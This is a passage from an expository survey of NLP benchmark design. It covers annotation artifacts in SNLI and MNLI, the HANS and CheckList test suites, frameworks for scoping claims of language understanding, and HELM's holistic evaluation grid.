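Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, which is part of GLUE, and in an older dataset called SNLI. They wrote three for each premise, one per label. The SNLI instructions included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Its hypotheses were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction.

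People who write many such sentences develop quick methods. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often produced an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one, a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or reason, and a contradiction by adding a negative word. "Animal" and "outdoors", both close to words in the sample answers, were among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a worker who turned "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". In the training data studied in that paper, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction.

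Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how much these habits revealed about the labels. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires seeing the premise, so the classifier must have relied on clues in the hypotheses' wording.

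This shows that the clues exist, but not that stronger models used them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore labelled test items "easy" if the classifier got them right and "hard" if it got them wrong. DIIN, the best of the three NLI models they tried, scored 87.6% on the easy items in MNLI's first test set and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard items may also be difficult for other reasons, which would explain some of the gap. But 64.1% is far above chance, so DIIN had learned more than the clues.

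Removing the clues afterwards is difficult. If a dataset's makers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI but 88% on items written by GPT-4.

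### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that models trained on MNLI would learn to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeated words from the premise. Among MNLI training items in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, 2,158 support this rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negative word that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn these items as a separate pattern and keep the rule.

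HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests three versions of the rule. The table gives an example where each one fails, and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
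| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that plausibly go together in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student".

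The same BERT model scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, where chance is 50%, its six scores average about 55%, but its score was near-perfect on one half of the test and very low on the other. A model that guessed would do about equally well on both halves. BERT's pattern is what we would expect from a model using the shortcut, and it would be hard to explain by general weakness in English.

People also found HANS difficult. McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of their 200 crowdworkers for missing at least one very easy control item, and the remaining 95 averaged only 76% accuracy. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using the shortcut.

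BERT's failures on HANS seem to come largely from its training data. Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on items that swapped the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training set, BERT's accuracy on all six parts of HANS rose to about 100%.

### CheckList

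HANS tests a few suspected shortcuts in one task. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is a method for writing test suites for almost any language task. It borrows from software engineering, where testers check a program's behaviour feature by feature without looking at its code. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test:

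- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, and the system fails if its answer changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way, or at least should not push it in the opposite direction.

The last two types don't require anyone to label the original text, because the tester only compares the answers before and after the change.

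Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to Google's commercial sentiment analysis system, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The results in the vocabulary row were as follows.

| Test type | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I despised that aircraft." | Negative | 15.0% |
| Invariance | Replace "that" with "when" in a tweet to an airline | No change | 16.2% |
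| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a complaint | Sentiment does not become more positive | 34.6% |

Systems failed much more often on negation. The next table gives failure rates for three commercial systems and for two research models that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on SST-2, the film review dataset used in GLUE.

| Test sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
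|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

About 18% of SST-2's validation sentences contain some form of negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right. That figure is weak evidence that BERT can handle negation, because a film review that contains "not" usually has other words that reveal the reviewer's opinion. The CheckList sentences leave out such words.

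Ribeiro and colleagues found similar failures in a BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD. When given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor, the model answered "Mark", and it failed every other item of this kind.

They also checked whether other people could use the method. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already had its own tests for negation, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate study, 18 people with experience in natural language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Participants without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth investigating. Those given a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given software that generated sentences from templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but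 most of the improvement came from the list.

### Methods for questions that an average cannot answer

In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Raji and colleagues describe several alternatives, including test suites, and cite CheckList as a recent example of a test suite. HANS also fits their description. Common kinds of sentence largely determine the score on an ordinary test set because they make up most of its source, whereas the designer of a test suite can include as many examples of a rare construction as they want.

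| Method | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Which kinds of input can the system handle? | Sentences with negation |
| Audit | Does the system work equally well for everyone it affects? | A set of faces balanced by gender and skin type |
| Adversarial testing | How small a change turns success into failure? | Two nearly identical sentences, only one of which the system gets right |
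| Error analysis | What do the wrong answers have in common? | Sarcastic reviews that a sentiment system misreads |
| Disaggregated analysis | Which groups does the average hide? | Separate error rates for men and women |
| Counterfactual analysis | Would the answer change if one detail were different? | The same sentence with another group's name in it |
| Ablation | Which part of the system produces the result? | Removing components one at a time |
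| Analysis of model properties | What does the system cost, and how stable is it? | Energy use, memory, and sensitivity to changes in training data |

One of CheckList's tests, a counterfactual analysis, found a gender bias that the SQuAD model's average score on SQuAD does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names so that the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the bias reversed.

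Error analysis can also reveal serious faults that barely affect the score. A translation that drops the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but may share nearly all its words with the correct version. Raji and colleagues note that BLEU and similar metrics measure such errors poorly. Ablation usually means removing parts of a system, but researchers can also remove parts of the test data, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they hid the premise.

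These methods produce detailed results that are hard to compare quickly across systems. Raji and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the purpose is to guide the next design rather than to identify the best system. A company that has to choose between two products quickly may consider it a drawback.

### Who chooses the skills

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a starting point and say the list is not exhaustive. Microsoft's team soon thought of others, such as sentiment that depends on an unstated expectation. For example, "There was no air conditioning" is a complaint, although none of its words expresses a negative opinion as "awful" does.

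Linguists have not settled on a list either, and AL Jallad and colleagues found that diagnostic sets do not share names for the phenomena they cover. GLUE's set puts negation under logic but words like "unaffordable" under word meaning. CLUE, a Chinese counterpart of GLUE, makes negation and double negation separate top-level categories. FraCaS, the 1990s suite that GLUE's makers drew on, has no logic category, and its makers deliberately left out items that depend on knowledge of the world. Scores for "negation" or "logic" from two suites can therefore measure different things. AL Jallad and colleagues propose that linguists agree on a common hierarchy, like an industrial standard.

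A longer list does not solve the problem. Chen and Gao (2022) built *CURRICULUM* in response to Raji and colleagues' criticism. It covers 36 "linguistic phenomena", each with its own dataset, including negation and conditionals but also puns, physical common sense and analytical reasoning. Chen and Gao started from three earlier collections, added harder kinds of reasoning, and chose among public English datasets. *CURRICULUM* is more systematic than GLUE and reports each phenomenon separately, but it still depends partly on which datasets already existed. Its open-ended categories are also subject to the old objection that no finite test can cover common sense.

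Templates can produce sentences that few people would write, such as "The senators paid in the office danced" in HANS. A thousand items from the same template are also much weaker evidence than a thousand different sentences, because a model that misreads the pattern may fail them all. CheckList's failure rates therefore do not show how often a customer would see an error. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to print tests with high failure rates, so their tables make the systems look worse than the full set of tests would.

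The commercial sentiment systems passed some of CheckList's tests, correctly treating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the systems are not unfair enough to fail a very simple test, not that they are fair.

BERT's perfect score on HANS after extra training is a clearer example of a good result that proves little. McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates left out, then tested BERT on those. It did well on some, but scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow, as "The tourists supported the authors" follows from "The authors were supported by the tourists". The only passives in its extra training were ones where the hypothesis did not follow, so it had probably learned to answer "no" to all of them. On a separate set of comparisons between people and animals, the extra training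 raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences where the hypothesis did not follow, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

### Scores of newer models

HANS remains difficult for BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models with ordinary training scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three parts where the shortcuts fail. The best training method that did not reduce accuracy on the half where the shortcuts work raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. Such results provide little evidence about much larger models, as Bowman's complaint about outdated evidence suggests.

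Scores on HANS have improved, though unevenly. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6%, close to chance, without examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without examples, compared with 52% for BERT.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, reported the two halves of HANS separately. Where the shortcuts fail, GPT-4 scored 100% on lexical overlap, 73.5% on subsequences and 80% on constituents. It scored above 95% on all three where the shortcuts work, so a gap remained for subsequences and constituents. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of MNLI hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%,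 although such odd sentences might confuse people too.

A higher HANS score can also come from a new bias. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The summaries exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model more likely to answer that the hypothesis did not follow. This helped on HANS, where the difficult items need that answer, but hurt performance almost everywhere else.

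The clues in MNLI still matter too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from NLI items and measured how much of each system's advantage over guessing survived:

share retained = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 87.8% under normal conditions and retained 72%, so it still got more than 72% of the items right when they contained no nouns. Language models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, retained 36% to 70% on MNLI. They retained only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer easy clues.

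The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been public for years. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from recent text, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known clues. With the nouns removed, all eight language models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items, even though none of them could have seen those items before. When the researchers instead removed the small grammatical words that carry the clues, the advantage reversed. They conclude that a model's ability to handle missing nouns on MNLI is better evidence about MNLI than about the model.

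Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. On unaltered items, it had the highest ANLI score of any system, 77.9%, but its MNLI score of 71.8% was 16 points below that of the much smaller RoBERTa. Grok was tested on only 400 items per dataset. RoBERTa probably did better on MNLI because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of MNLI examples and had learned how the dataset's crowdworkers wrote and labelled sentences, which helps almost nowhere else.

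## Splitting language understanding into tasks, skills, domains and formats

RoBERTa's score on MNLI supports the fairly specific claim that the model is good at labelling sentence pairs like those MNLI's crowdworkers wrote. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, want every claim that a system understands language to be limited in the same way. Researchers would state which skills, tasks, kinds of text and formats the claim covers, and claim nothing beyond them.

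Sugawara and Tsugita cite Raji and colleagues for the view that tests of general language understanding may be impractical because they invite false claims. But the split into skills, tasks, domains and formats is Sugawara and Tsugita's own. Raji and colleagues ask for tests of "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks" and do not say how to divide a broader ability. They also warn against trying to fix a general benchmark by expanding it. A researcher who ran hundreds of narrow tests and then claimed that a system understood language would be making the same mistake.

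### Understanding under a stated condition

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence somewhat like colour. On a simple account of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the game.

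Sugawara and Tsugita are inclined to accept this view of intelligence, but they reject Turing's game as a test. A machine may win only because the interrogator asked poor questions. The machine also has to hide any abilities that people lack. In the Loebner competition, which is based on the game, one winning program sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human typing speed. People can also fail the test. Judges in the same competition mistook a person for a machine because the person wrote long, informative, well-written paragraphs.

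So they replace the open-ended game with a test with specified content. In their formulation, a system understands language under a target condition c if and only if an average observer, given the system's results on a test under c, finds this probable enough. The condition c specifies the skills, tasks, data sources, input and output formats, and possible applications. The "average observer" stands for the people with a stake in the result, or experts who represent them, and "probable enough" means that the probability is above a threshold.

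A calculation with invented numbers shows how a test result can change an observer's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system understands hospital appointment letters under some condition c. A system that does would pass the test 90% of the time, and a system that relies on shortcuts would pass 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability after a pass should be:

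(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the designers remove most of the shortcuts, so that a system relying on them passes only 5% of the time, the same result raises the probability to 0.95. An observer who requires a probability of at least 0.9 would accept the claim only after this change.

The formulation applies to failures as well as successes, because a system that fails under one condition may still succeed under another. It also lets people with different theories of understanding use the same procedure. For example, someone who thinks understanding requires consistent internal representations can make those part of the test.

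However, the formulation leaves most of the hard decisions to the observers, who have to choose the condition and the threshold. They also need some prior idea of understanding, because the hypothesis they are judging contains the word. Taken literally, the "if and only if" implies that BERT understood sentence inference in 2018, when its MNLI score impressed observers, and stopped understanding it in 2019, when HANS exposed its shortcuts, although the model had not changed. Sugawara and Tsugita say they are describing how people come to know that a system understands, not what understanding is, and concede that the formulation may be incomplete. The formulation works better as a rule for when people may claim understanding than as a definition.

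### Why the four parts must be kept apart

A target condition is useful only if its parts mean different things, and researchers often confuse them. In *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) sorted more than 200 question answering and reading comprehension datasets. They found that the datasets' creators used "format" and "domain" in different senses and agreed even less about skills.

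Tasks and formats are easy to mix up because almost any language problem can be phrased as a question. Translation becomes "What is the translation of X into German?" and sentiment analysis becomes "What is the sentiment of X?" Rogers and colleagues judge whether question answering is the task or only the format by considering how easily the questions could be replaced with labels that have no content, such as numbers. The idea comes from *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (2019), by Gardner and four colleagues.

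If every item in a dataset asks for the sentiment of a sentence, the number 1 can replace the question without loss. A number and a name can replace "When was this person born?" But if the questions are open-ended, a system given only numbers has no information about what to look for, so understanding the question is part of the task. This is only a rough guide, since a few dozen templates could generate some question-answering datasets. It still prevents the overclaim that a high score on a thousand sentiment questions is evidence that a system understands questions.

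The format of a question affects what a system has to do to answer it. Given the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879", a system might have to copy the year from the text, choose between 1879 and 1880, say whether Einstein was born in 1880, or write its own answer. Guessing would get half the items right in the second and third formats and almost none in the others. Some formats also limit which questions can be asked. SQuAD answers must be copied from the passage, so it is hard to ask about the writer's intentions, which the passage may never state.

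"Domain" can mean either a topic or a kind of text. Health, for example, is a topic discussed in forums, encyclopedias and scientific papers. Researchers call both CoQA and MMQA "multi-domain", but CoQA mixes kinds of text (children's stories, news, Wikipedia and Reddit), while MMQA takes all its material from web articles and covers topics such as tourism, history and diseases. Some researchers also use "open-domain" to mean that the system receives no passage and has to find the information itself, which is a matter of format.

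A condition should also name the language, which Sugawara and Tsugita do not list separately. Questions that a system can answer in English by matching strings of letters can be very difficult in languages whose words change form more.

For skills, Rogers and colleagues propose five groups:

| Group | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Moving from accepted statements to a conclusion | "John wears white, Mary wears black. Who wears darker clothes?" |
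| Retrieval | Judging whether an answer is available and where to look | Noticing that a passage does not answer the question |
| Interpreting and manipulating input | Grasping words and numbers and operating on them | Working out what "it" refers to, or adding two figures |
| World modelling | Tracking places, times, causes and what people know | Working out which character knows a secret |
| Multi-step reasoning | Combining several steps | "Who played Sherlock Holmes, starred in Avengers and was born in London?" |

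One question can belong to several of these groups, because each group describes a different aspect of it. For example, answering the question about clothes requires understanding the word "darker" and making an inference.

A more serious problem is that a system may use a shortcut to answer a question without the skill the question seems to require. Rogers and colleagues conclude that whether a question requires a skill depends on the whole dataset as well as the question. Designers therefore cannot tell which skills their test measures by reading its questions one at a time.

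### The validity argument

Sugawara and Tsugita connect a test to a claim using the validity argument from educational testing, with SQuAD as their example. This argument has six inferences leading from a test's subject to the use of its scores, and each needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapt the same approach, compare such inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can invalidate the conclusion even if the other inferences hold.

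Domain definition is the inference that a test's items require the knowledge and skills that matter in the target domain. SQuAD's makers labelled the kinds of reasoning in a sample of questions, including using world knowledge and combining several sentences. Their list left out reasoning about time and cause, which is also part of reading, and an expert on human reading might have noticed the omission.

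Evaluation concerns the scoring. SQuAD's F1 is a single measure of word overlap, so it can't show which kind of reasoning went wrong. The items should also separate stronger systems from weaker ones. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how well each item does this. A common version is:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Suppose one system's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty and another's is one unit below. If a is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 88% and 12%. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item is much weaker evidence of which system is better.

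In this framework, generalization means that the result would be much the same if someone repeated the test with similar items and other annotators. SQuAD's makers described how they collected their data, which let Miller and colleagues repeat the procedure, but did not calculate how much the human score might vary. Sugawara and Tsugita also discuss the lower scores on Reddit posts and product reviews under generalization, but Freiesleben and Zezulka would count those as extrapolation because the source of the text had changed.

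Explanation is the inference that the score reflects the intended skill. Jia and Liang's decoy sentences misled systems with high SQuAD scores, which is evidence against this inference. Sugawara and Tsugita also recommend controlling the difficulty of items, for example by adding a simpler version of each question. Without this control, a test may show that a system has some of a skill but not how much.

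Extrapolation extends the claim to related tests. A system that does well on SQuAD should also do well on a similar dataset such as Natural Questions, and on basic tasks such as recognising names. Sugawara and Tsugita consider evidence of this optional, because a single test cannot include every related task. That is reasonable for people who build a test, but anyone who makes a claim about a different dataset needs the evidence.

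Utilization concerns decisions based on the score. A company choosing a system also needs to know its speed and running cost, whether it reproduces harmful stereotypes, and how easily someone could trick it, none of which SQuAD measures.

Sugawara and Tsugita turn the six inferences into a checklist of 16 questions. They admit that no single test is likely to satisfy all of them and that some conflict, since more varied items may be harder to label reliably. The checklist mainly helps identify missing evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that researchers should narrow a claim until the evidence supports it, then check the narrower claim in the same way.

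### A specification for one invented test

Suppose a group of hospitals wants software that helps its telephone staff answer questions about appointment letters. It could specify a test as follows:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Given one letter and one question about what the patient should do, choose the right answer |
| Skills | Exceptions, such as "unless" and "except" (400 items); the order of dates and times (400 items); both together (200 items) |
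| Domain | Outpatient letters that three English hospitals sent in 2025, drawn at random from those that contain the relevant features |
| Language | British English |
| Format | The full text of the letter, a written question and four options, one of them right |
| Use | Suggesting answers to telephone staff, who check the letter before they reply |
| Metric | Accuracy, overall and for each group of items; guessing scores 25% |
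| Answer key | Three clinic administrators answer each item separately, and the designers drop any item on which they disagree |
| Shortcut check | The same items with the letter hidden |

The first six rows make up the target condition. The last three provide evidence that a score under that condition means what the hospitals take it to mean. If a system scores 90% overall, that result bears on possible claims as follows:

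| Claim | Does the score support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system answered 900 of these 1,000 questions correctly. | Yes | This is the result itself. |
| It would get about 88% to 92% right on new items made in the same way. | Yes, if it did not see the test in training | The margin of error for 1,000 items is 1.9 points. |
| It gets its answers from the letters. | Not without the shortcut check | It might do well with the letters hidden. |
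| It does no better than guessing on exceptions. | No, the score rules this out | Even if all 100 mistakes were on the 400 exception items, it got 75% of them right. |
| It copes well with exceptions and dates together. | No | It could score 95% on each single skill and 70% on the combination. |
| It would do as well on other hospitals' letters. | No | The sample contains none. |
| It can write answers to patients' own questions. | No | It only chose between options. |
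| It reads the letters better than the staff do. | No | No staff took the test for comparison. |
| It can advise patients without supervision. | No | One answer in ten is wrong, and the score does not show how harmful the mistakes are. |
| It understands medical English. | No | The condition covers one kind of letter and two skills. |

Most of the unsupported claims could still be true. The hospitals could test several of them with little effort, for example by collecting 300 letters from a fourth hospital.

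### Repairing broad tests

Bowman and Dahl share part of this approach. Their goal is a machine that reliably understands everyday text within "some specific well-posed task, language variety, and topic domain". But they want a benchmark to cover everything a reader needs within those limits, and they do not propose dividing it by skill. They set out four criteria:

1. Validity: a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The items need to cover the full range of language in the domain and leave no way to reach near-human scores through shortcuts.
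2. Reliable annotation: the labels should be correct, and the designers should remove ambiguous items or score them in a way that allows for disagreement.
3. Statistical power: the test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between systems that matters.
4. Disincentives for bias: the benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward systems for having them.

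Bowman and Dahl believed in 2021 that no benchmark for a difficult task in a broad domain met all four.

The third criterion becomes expensive to meet as systems improve. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one mistake in twenty, and a few thousand test items are usually enough to detect the improvement. Raising it from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of mistakes but changes only one answer in 1,000, so detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as much data. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 simple inference items, each labelled ten times, would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

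Bowman and Dahl prefer broad tests partly because they doubt that good lists of skills exist. Experts who write test items tend to focus on features of language that researchers already study. This helps find particular faults, but it can skew a benchmark meant to guide work on a whole task. Bowman and Dahl think it is worth borrowing lists from outside the field, as Sugawara and others had done, but they are not sure that suitable lists will be available for most tasks or will be thorough enough to build datasets from.

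Bowman and Dahl's own validity criterion is difficult to apply without a list of skills, however. It requires a plausible way of testing every language-related behaviour that the task calls for, and designers can't check this without some idea of what those behaviours are. Sampling real questions isn't enough because, as Bowman and Dahl point out, the questions people type into a search engine depend on what they think it can answer. Designers have to decide what else to ask, and even an incomplete list of skills helps them find gaps. In one of the repairs Bowman and Dahl recommend, experts similarly add items to a crowdsourced test where they see that something is missing.

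A broad sample can also expose failures that nobody thought to list. The hospital test samples letters at random, but only from a pool selected for two skills. The hospitals would benefit from adding a few hundred letters chosen without regard to skill.

### Disagreement about what a task requires

If experts disagree about which skills a task needs, a specification may record only its authors' opinions. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 46 people who work on language technology about eight tasks. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines each task. No task received a 6 from everyone. Machine translation received relatively high ratings, but ratings for natural language inference and sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6.

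The survey measured how clear participants thought the definitions were. Two participants who both chose 5 may have had different definitions in mind, and nobody had to list the skills a task requires. The sample was small and mostly academic. Few ratings were below 4, so most participants thought the tasks were at least fairly well defined.

The same paper has better evidence of disagreement about skills. Subramonian and colleagues read the papers that introduced the benchmarks participants mentioned most often, and noted which capabilities the makers said they were testing. These capabilities overlapped but often differed between benchmarks for the same task. MNLI's makers, for instance, thought that inference should include handling many kinds of text, and criticised the older SNLI for drawing on only one. Some of the differences may have arisen because the makers didn't have room to mention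 every capability.

One MNLI item shows how such disagreement affects an answer key. The premise is "Isn't a woman's body her most personal property?" and the hypothesis is "Isn't a woman's body sacred property?" Three annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. They may all have read the sentences carefully and still disagreed, because the task description leaves it unclear whether one question can follow from another. A target condition could settle this by excluding questions or stating a rule for them, so disagreement of this kind is a reason to write a specification.

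Skills are harder to label. Rogers and colleagues cite research in which neither experts nor crowdworkers did particularly well at labelling the type of information needed to answer a question. They knew of only two attempts to compare skills across datasets, both using only 50 to 100 items per dataset. Designers who label items by skill should therefore have several people label each item independently and report how often the labels match.

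### Combinations of skills

Scores on separate skills do not show how well a system combines them. In the CheckList tests, for example, BERT failed far more often on negation when an unrelated remark came between the negative word and the opinion, a difference that a single score for "negation" would hide.

Testing every combination is hardly practical. Ten skills, eight tasks, ten domains and four answer formats give 3,200 combinations. Writing 1,000 items for each in one language would cost about $7 million at Bowman and Dahl's rates. Adding every pair of skills would raise the number to 17,600 and the cost to about $37 million.

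Sugawara and Tsugita expect people to choose conditions that suit their purposes rather than do this, and the hospitals in the example need only one. Researchers who want a wider view still have to select conditions, as HELM did when it laid out its tests on a grid. But a result under one condition provides little evidence about the others unless someone checks how well it carries over.

Developers can also abuse the freedom to choose conditions. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% under each of 100 conditions, and its developer tests it on 100 items for each. The chance of scoring 90% or more is about 0.6% under any one condition, but more than 40% under at least one of the 100. The developer could then publish only that result, with a precise and truthful description of the condition. Sugawara and Tsugita took the phrase "degrees of freedom" in their title from psychologists' work on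 this kind of selective reporting. They consider preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they see the results, a promising remedy for some studies but unsuitable for exploratory ones. With or without preregistration, developers could report how many conditions they tried.

### Overreading a narrow test

Even a careful claim such as "the system understands language under condition c" becomes overbroad if someone leaves out the condition. Skill names can also make results seem too general, since "handles negation" sounds much broader than "got 90% of these template sentences right".

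Subramonian and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers consider whether a benchmark's name overstates what it measures, and state what the field may conclude if a system does exceptionally well on it. Readers would be less likely to misinterpret results on the hospital test if it were called "Outpatient Letters" rather than "Medical Language Understanding".

Documenting a benchmark's limits may not be enough. SuperGLUE required competitors to run its gender bias test before they could see their other results, but according to Bowman and Dahl, a large majority of the papers that reported SuperGLUE test scores left out the bias result. Authors could just as easily leave out a target condition that appears only in a benchmark's documentation, so its makers would do better to put the most important limits in the name of the score.

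## HELM and a review of 445 benchmark papers: how design has responded

In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released a benchmark with a broad name, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), along with a list of what it leaves out. In the paper of the same name, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) explain that nobody can test every use of a language model or everything people want from one, so an evaluation that aims to be holistic should say what is missing.

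### A grid with marked gaps

Liang and colleagues designed HELM by first classifying possible tests and then choosing which ones to run, whereas GLUE and SuperGLUE started from datasets. They call each use of a language model, such as summarising news articles in English, a scenario, and define it by task, domain and language. HELM has 16 core scenarios covering six tasks: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, detection of toxic comments, and a mixed group of other classification problems. All are in English, though HELM also tests some varieties of English, such as African American English.

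HELM defines each scenario partly by its language, so readers can see that it doesn't test news summarisation in Swahili. The paper also has a chapter on missing scenarios, metrics, models and ways of prompting. The gaps include question answering in neglected English dialects and a metric for trustworthiness.

For each core scenario, the team tried to measure seven things:

| Metric | What it measures |
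|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good the answers are |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy in the worst case when the text changes slightly, for example through typing errors |
| Fairness | Accuracy in the worst case when, for example, the dialect changes |
| Bias | Social stereotypes in the text that the model writes |
| Toxicity | Abusive language in the text that the model writes |
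| Efficiency | The cost of training and running the model |

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 core scenarios and seven metrics. It added 26 targeted scenarios for skills and risks such as reasoning and disinformation, and tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, these models had results on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%.

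The extra metrics revealed faults that accuracy alone would have hidden. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%, on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. Small changes to the text reduced its accuracy to 38.9%.

The targeted scenarios also separate linguistic competence from knowledge of the world, which Raji and colleagues had criticised GLUE for mixing. Testing them separately revealed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate model on the core scenarios and on all the knowledge tests, was among the least accurate at irregular word forms. The models scored about the same on grammar overall, so their large differences on the core scenarios must have come mostly from something other than grammar.

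HELM addresses some of the 2021 criticisms better than others. Its makers chose scenarios partly for feasibility, so convenience still played a role. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering, including BoolQ, the SuperGLUE task in which Declerck and colleagues later found errors in the answer key. Classifying a dataset well does not correct such errors.

### Ranking by win rate

HELM publishes its results scenario by scenario, but it also ranks models by a single figure, the mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes. For each scenario, one works out the share of the other models that a given model beats, and then averages these shares:

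mean win rate = (share beaten in scenario 1 + … + share beaten in scenario 16) / 16

Ranking models by win rate avoids GLUE's problem of adding up scores in different units. But a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 50 points, and question answering makes up nine-sixteenths of the total only because nine of the 16 scenarios test it.

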